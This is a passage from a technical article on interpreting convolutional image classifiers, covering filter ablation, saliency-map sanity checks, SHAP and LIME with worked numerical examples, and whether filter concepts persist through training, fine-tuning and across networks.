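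However, these experiments chose filters for the damage they cause, whereas Freiesleben's prediction is about filters chosen by name. The ski-resort filters had suitable names, but that is one example. Zhou and colleagues tested more filters by training a simple classifier to predict which class a filter's removal would damage most, using only how well the filter matched each concept. The classifier was right for 38.7% of the filters in two networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. The names therefore help predict what a filter does for the network, although the classifier was wrong about most filters.

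Bau and colleagues tested this more directly in a generative adversarial network, a convolutional network that produces pictures instead of labels. Theirs generated pictures of churches, and they chose the 20 filters in one layer that best matched "tree" by IoU. Removing these filters reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" filters to be active added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

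Here the researchers chose filters by the objects they were named for, and removing the filters affected those objects. Freiesleben himself calls earlier work of this kind a strong step in the right direction. Still, almost half of the tree area remained, so other filters must also have been able to produce trees.

The results of removing filters together therefore weaken the second half of his critique, but only for groups of filters. He says he would accept that a network represents concepts in its units if "removing them destroys the functional role of the concepts in prediction". Removing a group of 20 filters comes close to meeting this condition for a scene class, but removing a single filter does not in these experiments, except perhaps for the waterfall filter.

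### When a removal misleads

A network may be using a filter even if removing that filter doesn't change the network's answer. Suppose two filters detect snow, and each outputs 4 for a photo of a ski resort. A later filter adds the two activations and subtracts 3, so it outputs 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. Removing either snow filter leaves 4 − 3 = 1, which may be enough for the right answer. Removing both gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Each snow filter would then look unimportant when tested alone, even though the answer depends on them.

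This may have affected the dispute over selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result when they removed single units, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed several together.

Training can also create redundancy. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in Conv5, switching off a random half of the layer's filters in every batch so that the network couldn't depend on any one of them. Removing any single filter then did much less damage to the worst-affected class, and far fewer filters could be named using Network Dissection. The network was about 2% less accurate but could still recognise scenes, so it had presumably spread the same kind of information over more filters. Removing filters from the layer below became more damaging.

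A drop in accuracy can also mislead, because silencing a filter may give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The filter that always outputs 5 is an extreme case. Removing 492 filters at once disturbs the network much more than removing one, yet the network could still recognise ski resorts, which is surprising. We can therefore be fairly confident that the 20 remaining filters carry most of what the network needs for that class. The fall to 2.1% accuracy over all classes is harder to interpret, since it may reflect both missing information and unfamiliar inputs to the later layers.

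*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* recommends comparing each removal with removals of similar components from the same layer, on data that was not used to choose them. It also warns against using a score that is already too low to fall much further. With only 20 filters left, for example, removing another could hardly reduce overall accuracy.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 also improved results for some classes. In an overall score, these gains partly cancel the losses on other classes, which is another reason to look at classes separately.

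Even a perfect ablation tests only one trained network. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, points out that it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective filters. They added a term to the loss that discourages selectivity during training, and found that networks could perform as well without selectivity, or sometimes better. A scene network may use its snow filter even though another network could recognise ski resorts without one.

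### Newer causal tests

Some recent experiments change the image instead of the filter. *LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to name units in vision networks, includes a check that uses an image generator to remove the named object from a photograph. In a ResNet-50, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the unit with that name almost to zero. This is better evidence for a name than a list of strongly activating photographs, but it measures only the unit's response, which would be the same even if the unit had no effect on the network's output.

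A unit can also be active for a class while lowering that class's score. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) separates a unit's activation from its contribution, which is its effect on the output. For example, if a channel has an activation of 5 for ski resorts and a weight of −1 in the "ski resort" score, its contribution is −5, and removing it would make the network more confident of the right answer. In the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing groups of units whose activations were associated with a class hurt performance on other classes more than on that class. Names based on these units' activations could therefore misdescribe their effect on the output, even if they accurately describe when the units respond.

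Other tests compare chosen channels with random ones. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) works backwards from each channel to a picture, and ranks the channels by how much of that picture falls on the tail of a Birman cat in one photograph. High-ranking channels influenced the network's predictions more than low-ranking ones, and the same ranking also worked for other photographs of that class.

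*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests both whether filters can produce an answer and whether the network needs them. It looks up the eight filters most associated with a target class in a stored description of a CIFAR-10 network, then amplifies their activations while the network processes an image of a different class. This changed the network's answer to the target class in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. Setting the chosen filters to zero also disrupted the network's recognition of photographs it had previously classified correctly.

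The random filters were amplified by the same amount, so the strength of the amplification alone can't explain the difference. But at strengths of 30 to 70, the activations were probably far outside the range that photographs produce, so the test is better evidence of what the filters can make the network do than of what they normally do. Removing filters is closer to normal use, and the paper concludes from those tests that populations of filters, rather than single ones, produce the network's answers.

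## Explaining a filter and explaining the network's output

A filter explanation describes what makes one part of a network respond, while an output explanation accounts for the whole network's answer. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, placing Network Dissection among the filter explanations and heat maps for a class among the output explanations.

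An explanation of a filter and an explanation of the network's output are easy to confuse because they can look alike. A bright patch over a dog's head in a photograph could show where one filter responds or which pixels raised the network's score for "dog". The patch is evidence of a filter that detects dog heads only in the first case.

### How to explain an answer

Most explanations of an image classifier's output deal with one photograph and one class score, S, the number the network computes for a class before it turns all the scores into probabilities.

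A saliency map gives every pixel a number for its importance to S. The simplest version is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of calculation to alter an image, while a saliency map displays the result. Guided backpropagation, a variant, sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the layers, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

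Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is the feature map of filter k and Z is the number of positions in it. The first line averages the gradient over all positions, which gives each filter a weight for this class. The second line multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, and removes negative values.

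LIME and SHAP don't look inside the network at all. Both divide the photograph into regions, hide different combinations of regions, and record the scores. Suppose a photograph of a ski resort has only two regions, a snowy slope and a group of skiers, and the network gives these scores for "ski resort":

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Slope only | 2 |
| Skiers only | 1 |
| Both | 5 |

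SHAP uses Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. A region's value is the change in the score when it appears, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear. The slope adds 2 if it comes first and 5 − 1 = 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The skiers add 1 if they come first and 3 if they come second, so their value is 2. The two values add up to 5, the difference between the full score and the score with nothing visible.

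LIME fits a weighted sum to the same scores. It normally gives more weight to versions closer to the original, but if all four versions count equally, the best fit is −0.5 + 3 for the slope + 2 for the skiers. This predicts 4.5 for the full photograph instead of 5, because a sum can't express that the slope and the skiers together raise the score by more than their separate effects added up. Exact Shapley values soon become impossible to calculate as the number of regions grows. A comparison in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses 80 regions per image, which have about 10²⁴ combinations, and draws only 2,208 samples.

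LIME's weighted sum is a surrogate, a small, simple model that imitates the network. Other surrogates imitate the network on a whole collection of images. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ELUDE, a linear classifier that copies a network's predictions using labelled concepts. A surrogate can match the network's predictions for different reasons. If every snowy photograph in the collection also contains mountains, the surrogate might rely on mountains where the network relies on snow, and the two would still agree on every image.

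### Do saliency maps depend on training?

A program that traces edges would highlight the bird in a photograph, so a saliency map that highlights the bird doesn't necessarily depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence using Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the first layer, and compared the new maps with the original ones after each step.

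The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed, even when nothing the network had learned remained.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. With both methods, the outline of the bird remained visible after many steps, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately. The outline remained largely because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, the background pixels are all 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

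Adebayo and colleagues also trained smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with all the labels shuffled. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces part of the problem to convolution itself. In a network with one random three-by-three filter, a ReLU, and an output that sums the whole feature map, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby activations are above zero. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so a map of the gradient shows the edge even though the network has learned nothing. Such a map is therefore not evidence that training taught a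 network about birds.

### Objections to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain some of the failures. ImageNet photographs often have one object in the middle. If the maps from a random network and a trained network both highlight that object, they will be similar even if the method is sensitive to training.

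Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which this could not happen. In one, each image was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one, so the method can respond to training. They support this with example maps rather than a score, and the result is of little help with an ordinary photograph, where the map might look the same whether or not the network was trained.

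In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the checks to rank methods. They compared the checks with an occlusion test, which blurs the patches a map rates most important and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the plain gradient on this test, although the gradient did better on the sanity checks.

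Noise improves a map's result on a sanity check that randomises the network's weights in steps. A map of random dots would change completely after every step, which counts as a good result, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. The upper layers also can't restore information that the lower layers discard. If a smooth lake surface produces no activation in the twelfth layer of VGG-16, the lake can't affect the score whatever the weights above that layer are, so a correct map should leave it dark before and after those weights are randomised. ResNets have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed similar, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

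Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the checks but recommend using them only to test whether randomisation has any effect on a map. Recent work mostly follows this view. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as one diagnostic among several, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that passing it is necessary but not sufficient.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeats the test on newer methods and also measures the many routes along which a method such as LRP sends the score back through the network to the pixels. A map records only where these routes end. When the researchers completely randomised VGG-16, one version of LRP still produced maps with a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals. For the two methods whose routes they compared, the routes changed about as much as randomisation could change them. Across images, the similarity of two maps barely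 predicted the similarity of their routes (the correlation was at most 0.19). A map can therefore mark the important pixels correctly without showing how the network used them.

The same study shows that the map that stays closest to the object isn't always the most accurate. On a vision transformer, its best new method scored 0.711 for keeping within the object's outline, against 0.644 for the best earlier method. But versions of LRP were better at finding the pixels whose removal lowered the network's score. A network can rely on the background, and a map that stays on the object would not show this.

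### Three filters and one answer

The difference between explaining filters and explaining an answer is easiest to see in the last step of a network. In a ResNet, this step averages each filter's feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages. The weights belong to the class, so "ski resort" has one set and "lake" has another. Suppose only three filters are active for a certain photograph, their names are correct, and the bias is zero:

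| Filter | Mean activation | Weight for "ski resort" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Snow | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Water | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The score is 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.9. The sky filter is the most active but affects the score least. Switching it off would lower the score only to 0.5, while switching off the snow filter would lower it to −0.6 and switching off the water filter would raise it to 1.9.

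From the names alone, we could learn that the photograph contains sky, snow and water, but not that snow determined the answer or that water counted against it. Adding the activations would make things worse, because sky would seem the most important.

To see what a heat map leaves out, let each feature map have four positions. The sky filter gives 8 at both top positions, the snow filter gives 4 at the bottom left, and the water filter gives 8 at the bottom right. These numbers have the averages in the table. Multiplying by the class weights gives

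```
0.8    0.8
6.0   -4.0
```

This is the Grad-CAM map before its last step, up to a constant factor. The last step, a ReLU, turns the −4 into 0. The map correctly highlights the bottom left corner, but a viewer can't tell whether the network responded to snow there, to white ground, or to the slope's shape. The bottom right corner looks as if it had no effect, though it lowered the score by more than the sky raised it.

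The contributions record these effects exactly, but without the names they are just 0.4, 1.5 and −1.0 for three numbered filters, and without the feature maps they don't show where in the image the filters responded. They also explain only the score for "ski resort", not why it was higher than the score for another class. Suppose the weights for "lake" are 0.1, −0.5 and 0.4. The score for "lake" is then 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.7, so "ski resort" scores 0.2 higher. Snow accounts for 2.0 of the difference and water for −1.8. The sky adds 0.4 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two classes.

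Guo and colleagues raise this problem for heat maps of similar birds. The maps for two species of hummingbird may both cover the head and throat, so they don't explain why the network chose one species over the other.

Binder and colleagues show that strong activations usually dominate the output when the weights are random. If two filters have activations of 4 and 1 and their weights come from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, the weaker filter makes the larger contribution only about 16% of the time. Activation is therefore a reasonable first guess at how much a filter contributes. But training adjusts the weights to suit the task, and a filter for something as common as sky may end up with a small one.

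The activations of different filters also have no common scale. If we divide all the sky filter's weights and its bias by ten, its mean activation falls from 4 to 0.4. If we then multiply its class weights by ten, the network gives the same scores as before for every photograph. The sky filter has gone from the most active of the three to the least active, but its contribution is still 0.4.

### The same outputs from different filters

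Rescaling a filter changes its activations but leaves its name alone. Two networks can also give identical outputs with filters that need different names. Suppose the layer below provides two signals that are never negative, s for snow and t for trees. Network A has a snow filter and a tree filter, with class weights of 2 and 1:

score = 2 · ReLU(s) + 1 · ReLU(t) = 2s + t

Network B has a filter that responds to either snow or trees, and a tree filter with a negative class weight:

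score = 2 · ReLU(s + t) − 1 · ReLU(t) = 2s + t

The networks agree on every possible photograph, but not when someone changes a filter. For a photograph with s = 3 and t = 2, the scores are:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 8 | 8 |
| Same photograph without trees | 6 | 6 |
| Tree filter switched off | 6 | 10 |

Trees in the photograph raise the score by 2 in both networks. LIME and SHAP would give the same explanation for A and B, because they use only inputs and outputs. The tree filters in A and B respond to exactly the same thing, but the filter raises the score in A and lowers it in B, where it corrects for another filter that responds to trees. Someone who looked only at B's tree filter would wrongly conclude that trees count against "ski resort".

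We therefore can't learn which filters a network has from an explanation of its output. The rotation experiments support this, since a network can keep its outputs after its nameable filters are gone. Barez and colleagues describe a more practical version of the problem, in which one network relies on robust features and another on a brittle shortcut, and both give the same outputs. No photograph could distinguish A from B, but if these two networks agree only on a test set, other photographs may reveal the difference.

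Some output explanations do depend on the network's inner workings, which is not always an advantage. In network A, guided backpropagation gives trees an importance of 1, the same as the true gradient. In network B, the value that passes back through the tree filter is −1, so the method replaces it with 0 and leaves only the 2 from the other filter. This doubles the importance of trees, although the two networks behave the same way.

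### Names without connections

Knowing what each filter detects doesn't explain the output either, because the next layer can combine the same filters in different ways. Suppose one filter detects windows and another detects wheels, and each gives 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise. A filter in the next layer adds their outputs. With a bias of 0, it responds to a window or a wheel, so it would be active for a house. With a bias of −1, it responds only when both are present. If its weight for wheels is −1 and its bias is 0, it responds to windows without wheels.

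The arrangement also matters, because a convolutional filter has a separate weight for each place in its window. In *Zoom In*, an article about InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a filter that detects cars. It takes its input partly from filters for car windows, car bodies and wheels in the layer below. Its weights for car windows are positive towards the top and negative towards the bottom, and its weights for wheels are the reverse. Olah and colleagues call a group of filters and the weights that connect them a circuit.

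The circuit is more informative than the name "car". For example, it implies that an upside-down car should activate the filter much less, which someone could test. It also makes the name more credible, because the weights are separate evidence from the photographs that activate the filter most.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used their account of how the same network's curve detectors work to write weights by hand, and their artificial detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a researcher who had only the name "curve detector" would not know which weights to write.

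Barez and colleagues say the programme that grew out of this work treats networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. A circuit for one filter covers only part of the network. The car circuit explains how the filter detects cars in general. To explain why the network called a particular photograph a sports car, we would also need the activations for that photograph and the connections from the car filter to the final score. These connections may be hard to follow, since Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads its information about cars over several filters that mainly respond to dogs.

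### From named filters to one decision

Guo and colleagues tried to cover the last part of this route by combining filter names with contributions. They studied a network that recognises species of birds, using photographs with written descriptions such as "red cheek patch" or "long black bill". For each filter in the last convolutional layer, they estimated how likely each attribute is to be what the filter detects:

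P(attribute | filter) ∝ P(attribute) · Σ activation of the filter on each image with that attribute

The sum uses normalised activations, and rarer attributes start with a higher P(attribute) because they are more informative. For a new photograph, the method multiplies each filter's mean activation by its class weight, as in the three-filter example, and normalises the results. It uses these as weights to average the attribute probabilities, then puts the top five attributes into a sentence. In one such sentence, the method explains the answer "American pipit" by a short beak, a yellow and white breast, a brown crown and a yellow throat.

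The method can assign several likely attributes to a filter, which is an advantage over giving each filter a single name. Guo and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to both blue heads and black heads. They argue that the activity of other filters shows which one is present. The head is probably blue if a filter for blue heads alone is also active, and probably black if it isn't.

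The formula supports only half of this, because it counts an active blue filter as evidence for blue but doesn't count a silent one as evidence for black. Suppose the mixed filter gives blue and black a probability of 0.5 each, and the blue filter gives blue a probability of 1. If both filters are active and equally important, the average is 0.75 for blue and 0.25 for black. If the blue filter is silent and gets a weight of zero, the average is 0.5 for each.

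The attributes could also be wrong because Guo and colleagues ignore where in the photograph a filter responds, so every attribute of a bird gets equal credit for an activation on its head. They rely on many photographs to correct this, which works only if the attributes vary independently. If every species with a red throat in the collection also has a straight bill, the method can't show which of the two a filter detects.

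*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (Nguyen, Weller and colleagues, 2021) takes a simpler approach, called FilTag. FilTag averages each filter's activations over all images of a class and tags the most active filters in each layer with the name of that class. One filter in VGG-16 received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", which suggests that it detects a black and yellow pattern. To explain the network's answer for one photograph, FilTag collects the tags of the filters that the photograph activates most and finds the most frequent ones.

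When each class was assigned as a tag to its top 25% of filters, an image's class was among the 50 most frequent tags about 80% of the time. A random list of 50 of the 1,000 classes would include it 5% of the time, so the tags are informative. But the average filter then has 250 tags, and a list of 50 class names is a long explanation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that filters become harder to interpret as the number of tags grows.

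The tags were more useful for explaining individual errors. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a mortarboard, the flat cap graduates wear, as an academic gown. Both objects were in the picture, and filters with each tag were active. In another case, the network was 99% confident that an old computer was a cash machine. The most common tags were "cash machine", "screen", "CD player" and "file". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains mostly modern computers seen from the front, and that training on photographs of old computers from the side would help.

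These explanations are plausible, but FilTag uses activations and ignores the class weights. In the three-filter example, the water filter could be listed as support for "ski resort" even though it lowered that class's score. The tags for the old computer show which classes usually activate the same filters. Finding out which of those filters produced the mistake would require calculating their contributions or running an ablation.

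### Which explanation suits which purpose

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware used. Creel wrote about scientific computing in general, but each kind has a rough counterpart in a convolutional network.

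Someone who wants to audit one decision needs run transparency. If a person asks why the network labelled their photograph "ski resort", the named contributions and a heat map for that photograph are a good start. An auditor can check the map by blurring a copy of the photograph and restoring the regions marked most important, which should raise the score quickly if the map is accurate. A complete account of how the snow filter works would add little, but the auditor does need the actual input. If a faulty program had swapped the red and blue channels before the photograph reached the network, the filters' names could all be right and still not reveal why the answer was wrong.

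Finding a spurious cue, such as a logo that appears in many photographs of one class, calls for functional transparency because it concerns the network's general behaviour. One heat map with a bright logo might be an accident. Wan and colleagues describe SpRAy, which groups the heat maps of many photographs by similarity, so that a cue the network uses repeatedly forms its own group. Filter names can also help, since a logo filter with a large weight for "ski resort" would be suspicious even before anyone found a photograph that the network misclassified. But the absence of a logo filter would not rule out such a cue, because the cue could depend on a combination of filters.

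Repairing the network requires structural transparency. Suppose its owner decides that trees should no longer count towards "ski resort" and switches off the tree filter. In network A this works, and the example photograph's score falls from 8 to 6, the score it would have without the trees. In network B it makes the problem worse, because the remaining filter counts each tree twice as much as before. The owner could not have foreseen this from any heat map based only on inputs and outputs, and knowing the filter's correct name would have made the mistake more likely.

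## Whether a filter keeps its meaning

The sixth condition of a memory claim is that the filter still responds to its concept after further training, or on other kinds of images. Every filter's weights stay the same once training stops, so fixed weights are not evidence that a filter has kept its meaning. A filter's response is stable if the same images still activate it, and its role is stable if later layers still use that response in the same way.

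A filter's weights, response or role can change without the others. Retraining only the last layer changes a filter's role but not its response. Retraining only the layers below the filter can change its response without changing its weights.

### During training

Bau and colleagues saved copies of an AlexNet at intervals while training it on scenes, and ran Network Dissection on each copy. Filters for objects and parts began to appear in the last convolutional layer after about 10,000 iterations, while the normal training run lasted 300,000. At 256 images per iteration, that is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. They found no sign that filters switch between categories of concept, such as from textures to objects.

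But individual filters changed. Zhou and colleagues followed six of them. One already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass through the training data. Two others first detected roads, then one became a car filter and the other an airplane filter. These changes may be smaller than they seem from the labels. Cars and airplanes often stand on something like a road, so a road filter could become a car or airplane filter by narrowing its response from the whole scene to the vehicle.

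*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConceptEvo, a method for following such changes across a whole network. For each neuron (in a convolutional layer, one filter's channel), ConceptEvo collects the ten images that activate it most strongly. It builds a map on which neurons with the same top images are close together, and gives each image a position that fits the neurons it activates. To place a neuron from another stage of training, ConceptEvo averages the positions of that neuron's ten images. If the average moves from an area of dark backgrounds to an area of birds' heads, the neuron's concept has changed.

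People's groupings of neurons largely matched the map. Each of 260 participants looked at sets of six neurons, five from one area of the map and one chosen at random, and picked the ones that seemed to belong together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 for neurons from one fully trained network and 0.86 for neurons from different networks and stages of training.

One neuron in an InceptionV3 network first responded to dark backgrounds, then to dark-eyed circles, and finally to heads with a dark eye. In a VGG-16, a neuron switched from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, which helped the network recognise bow ties, since more than 70% of the bow-tie photographs show a person wearing one. These changes may not contradict the finding that filters don't move between categories, because Network Dissection only reports concepts that are in Broden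 and may have had no label for what these neurons detected early on. Park and colleagues also chose their examples from the changes that mattered most to a class.

Park and colleagues tested whether the changes affected the network's answers by undoing them. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much their change should help a given class, then replaced the feature maps of one quarter of the neurons with maps the same neurons had produced earlier in training. Accuracy fell most when they replaced the top quarter's maps, and sometimes rose when they replaced the bottom quarter's. Old maps could disturb the later layers because those layers have since adapted to new ones, but that problem affects every quarter, so it can't easily explain why the results differed between them.

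Training can also wipe out concepts a network has already learned. When Park and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with steps five times the recommended size, its accuracy collapsed and almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer began responding to backgrounds. Another 40 passes through the data did not restore the variety of concepts. An InceptionV3 collapsed less severely and recovered both its accuracy and the variety of its concepts. The measure of variety describes how widely the neurons as a group are spread over the map, so it could return to its old value even if every neuron ended up with a different concept.

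### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a network further on a new task, starting from the weights it learned on an old one. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to classify scenes, and another trained on scenes to classify ImageNet's objects. They then compared the labels of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer before and after:

| Fine-tuning | Filters with the same label | Filters with a new label |
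|---|---|---|
| From objects to scenes | 139 | 117 |
| From scenes to objects | 135 | 121 |

Slightly more than half of the filters kept their labels. This is far more than we would expect if fine-tuning had replaced the old filters with new ones, because a new filter would rarely get the same label by chance. But even the filters that kept their labels now contribute to different scores. For example, a dog filter that used to contribute to the scores for dog breeds now contributes to the scores for kitchens and pastures.

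The changes often suit the new task. In the network that moved from objects to scenes, one dog filter became a horse filter and another became a cow filter, which fits a scene collection that includes pastures and corrals. In the network that moved from scenes to objects, several filters became dog filters, which would help distinguish ImageNet's many dog breeds.

Another filter's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, passing through "white" and "crystalline". Perhaps the filter responded to a bright, uneven white texture all along, and fine-tuning changed which concept matched that texture best rather than making the filter forget dogs.

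Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each filter, so a tiny change in the filter's response can change the label. Suppose a filter has an IoU of 0.060 with "dog" and 0.055 with "waterfall", and fine-tuning swaps the two scores. The label changes from "dog" to "waterfall", although the filter matches dogs almost as well as before. If the IoU with "dog" had fallen to 0.002 instead, we could fairly say that the filter forgot dogs. The label change is the same in both cases, so we need the filter's scores for both concepts before and after fine-tuning.

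Zhou and colleagues compared the old and new concepts of the 117 filters whose labels changed in the move from objects to scenes. The two concepts had a similar shape for 47 filters, a similar texture for 31 and similar colours for 18. For 13 they were similar types of object, and only 8 filters showed no clear similarity. This suggests that fine-tuning usually adapts what a filter already detects. However, "similar" is a loose standard, and people might also find a shared shape, texture or colour in many random pairs of concepts, so a count for such pairs would make the comparison stronger.

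### Filters that depend on their neighbours

A filter can keep its response exactly and still become less useful. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split ImageNet's classes into two halves of 500, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first few layers of a trained network, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and trained again. They froze the copied layers in some versions and let them change in others.

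| Copied layers come from | Copied layers during retraining | Accuracy compared with the original network |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on the same classes | Frozen | Equal with one or two layers copied, lower with three to six, and worst with four or five |
| A network trained on the same classes | Free to change | About equal |
| A network trained on the other classes | Frozen | Almost equal with one or two layers copied, slightly lower with three, and clearly lower with four to seven |
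| A network trained on the other classes | Free to change | 1.6% higher on average |

The first row is surprising because when Yosinski and colleagues split the network in the middle and trained new upper layers on the copied filters, accuracy fell below the original network's 62.5%. The task was the same, and the copied filters had the same weights and gave the same response to every photograph. The original upper layers had reached 62.5% with these filters, so that accuracy was possible.

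They explain this by co-adaptation. When neighbouring layers are trained together, their filters come to depend on each other in ways that training one side alone can't recover. A filter in the fourth layer may therefore be useful only with the particular filters trained alongside it. Copying it into another network along with all the layers below it would preserve what it responds to but lose part of what made that response useful.

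The loss of accuracy on new classes in the third row could come from broken co-adaptation as well as from copied filters being too specialised for the old classes. The first row gives the loss from splitting alone. Comparing the two rows, Yosinski and colleagues attribute most of the damage at layers three to five to broken co-adaptation, with specialisation dominating only at layers six and seven. The network's first five layers are convolutional and its last three are not, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that convolutional filters stop being useful when the classes change.

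The last row shows that something from the first task can survive a long period of further training. These networks trained for another 450,000 iterations on the new classes, with every layer free to change, and still did better than networks trained only on those classes. Extra training time doesn't explain the improvement, because networks that trained equally long, but on the same classes both times, were on average 1.4% less accurate than the networks that switched classes. The experiment measured the accuracy of whole networks, so it can't show that any individual filter kept its old concept.

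### On unfamiliar images

Researchers usually name filters based on their responses to photographs, and a name may not describe how the filter responds to other images, even though the network hasn't changed. Suppose a filter named "dog" responds mainly to fur. A line drawing of a dog has no fur, so the filter may output zero, while a photograph of a fur coat activates it strongly.

When a filter is applied to medical scans instead of photographs, the name of a simple pattern may still fit it even if the name of an object would be meaningless. For the AlexNet filter named both "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk", either name could predict the same responses on photographs of streets. On a chest X-ray, the filter might well respond to the ribs, which would fit "horizontal lines" but not "crosswalk".

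*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a study of matching neurons in different networks, includes examples with sketches and cartoons. A program runs a sketch through an image-recognition network and records the feature maps of certain neurons. It then adjusts the input of an image generator until the matching neurons in the generator produce similar maps. The resulting pictures look like photographs but keep the layout and pose of the sketch. They would be unlikely to keep them if the neurons had responded to the wrong places in the sketch. But the program uses many neurons at once, so a few could fail without spoiling the picture, and a handful of examples is too few to estimate how often any one neuron fails.

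Yosinski and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar objects rather than drawings. They divided ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things, and transferred frozen layers from one group to the other. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% when the classes were split at random, which made the two halves similar. The copied layers still did better than layers with random weights.

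These numbers measure how useful whole layers are, and two of the seven layers are not convolutional. Measuring whether a filter keeps its name would require labelled drawings or scans and a score such as IoU for the same filter on both kinds of image. A filter could score badly and still help a new network classify drawings, if it responds to them consistently in some other way.

### Matching filters between networks

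A memory claim might seem more secure if separately trained networks all developed the same filters. Bau and colleagues trained their scene network again from three different random starts and got similar numbers of nameable filters each time, but the filters themselves could still differ.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared the filters themselves in four networks based on AlexNet, trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 58.8%. For each filter in one network, they looked in the same layer of another network for the filter whose activations correlated most with its own across all validation images and positions.

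They had to compare activations because the weights of deep filters aren't directly comparable. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) explains that all first-layer filters take the same pixels as input, so their weights can be compared between networks. But each first-layer filter supplies one input channel to the second layer, and these channels differ between networks, so second-layer weights can't be compared until someone matches the channels.

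Many filters had no good match. These are the shares of filters in the first network with no partner in the second at a correlation above 0.5:

| Layer | Filters without a match |
|---|---|
| Conv1 | 17% |
| Conv2 | 37% |
| Conv3 | 63% |
| Conv4 | 92% |
| Conv5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a weak match, because one filter's activations then account for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. In Conv5, where people most often look for object filters, three out of four filters had no match even this strong.

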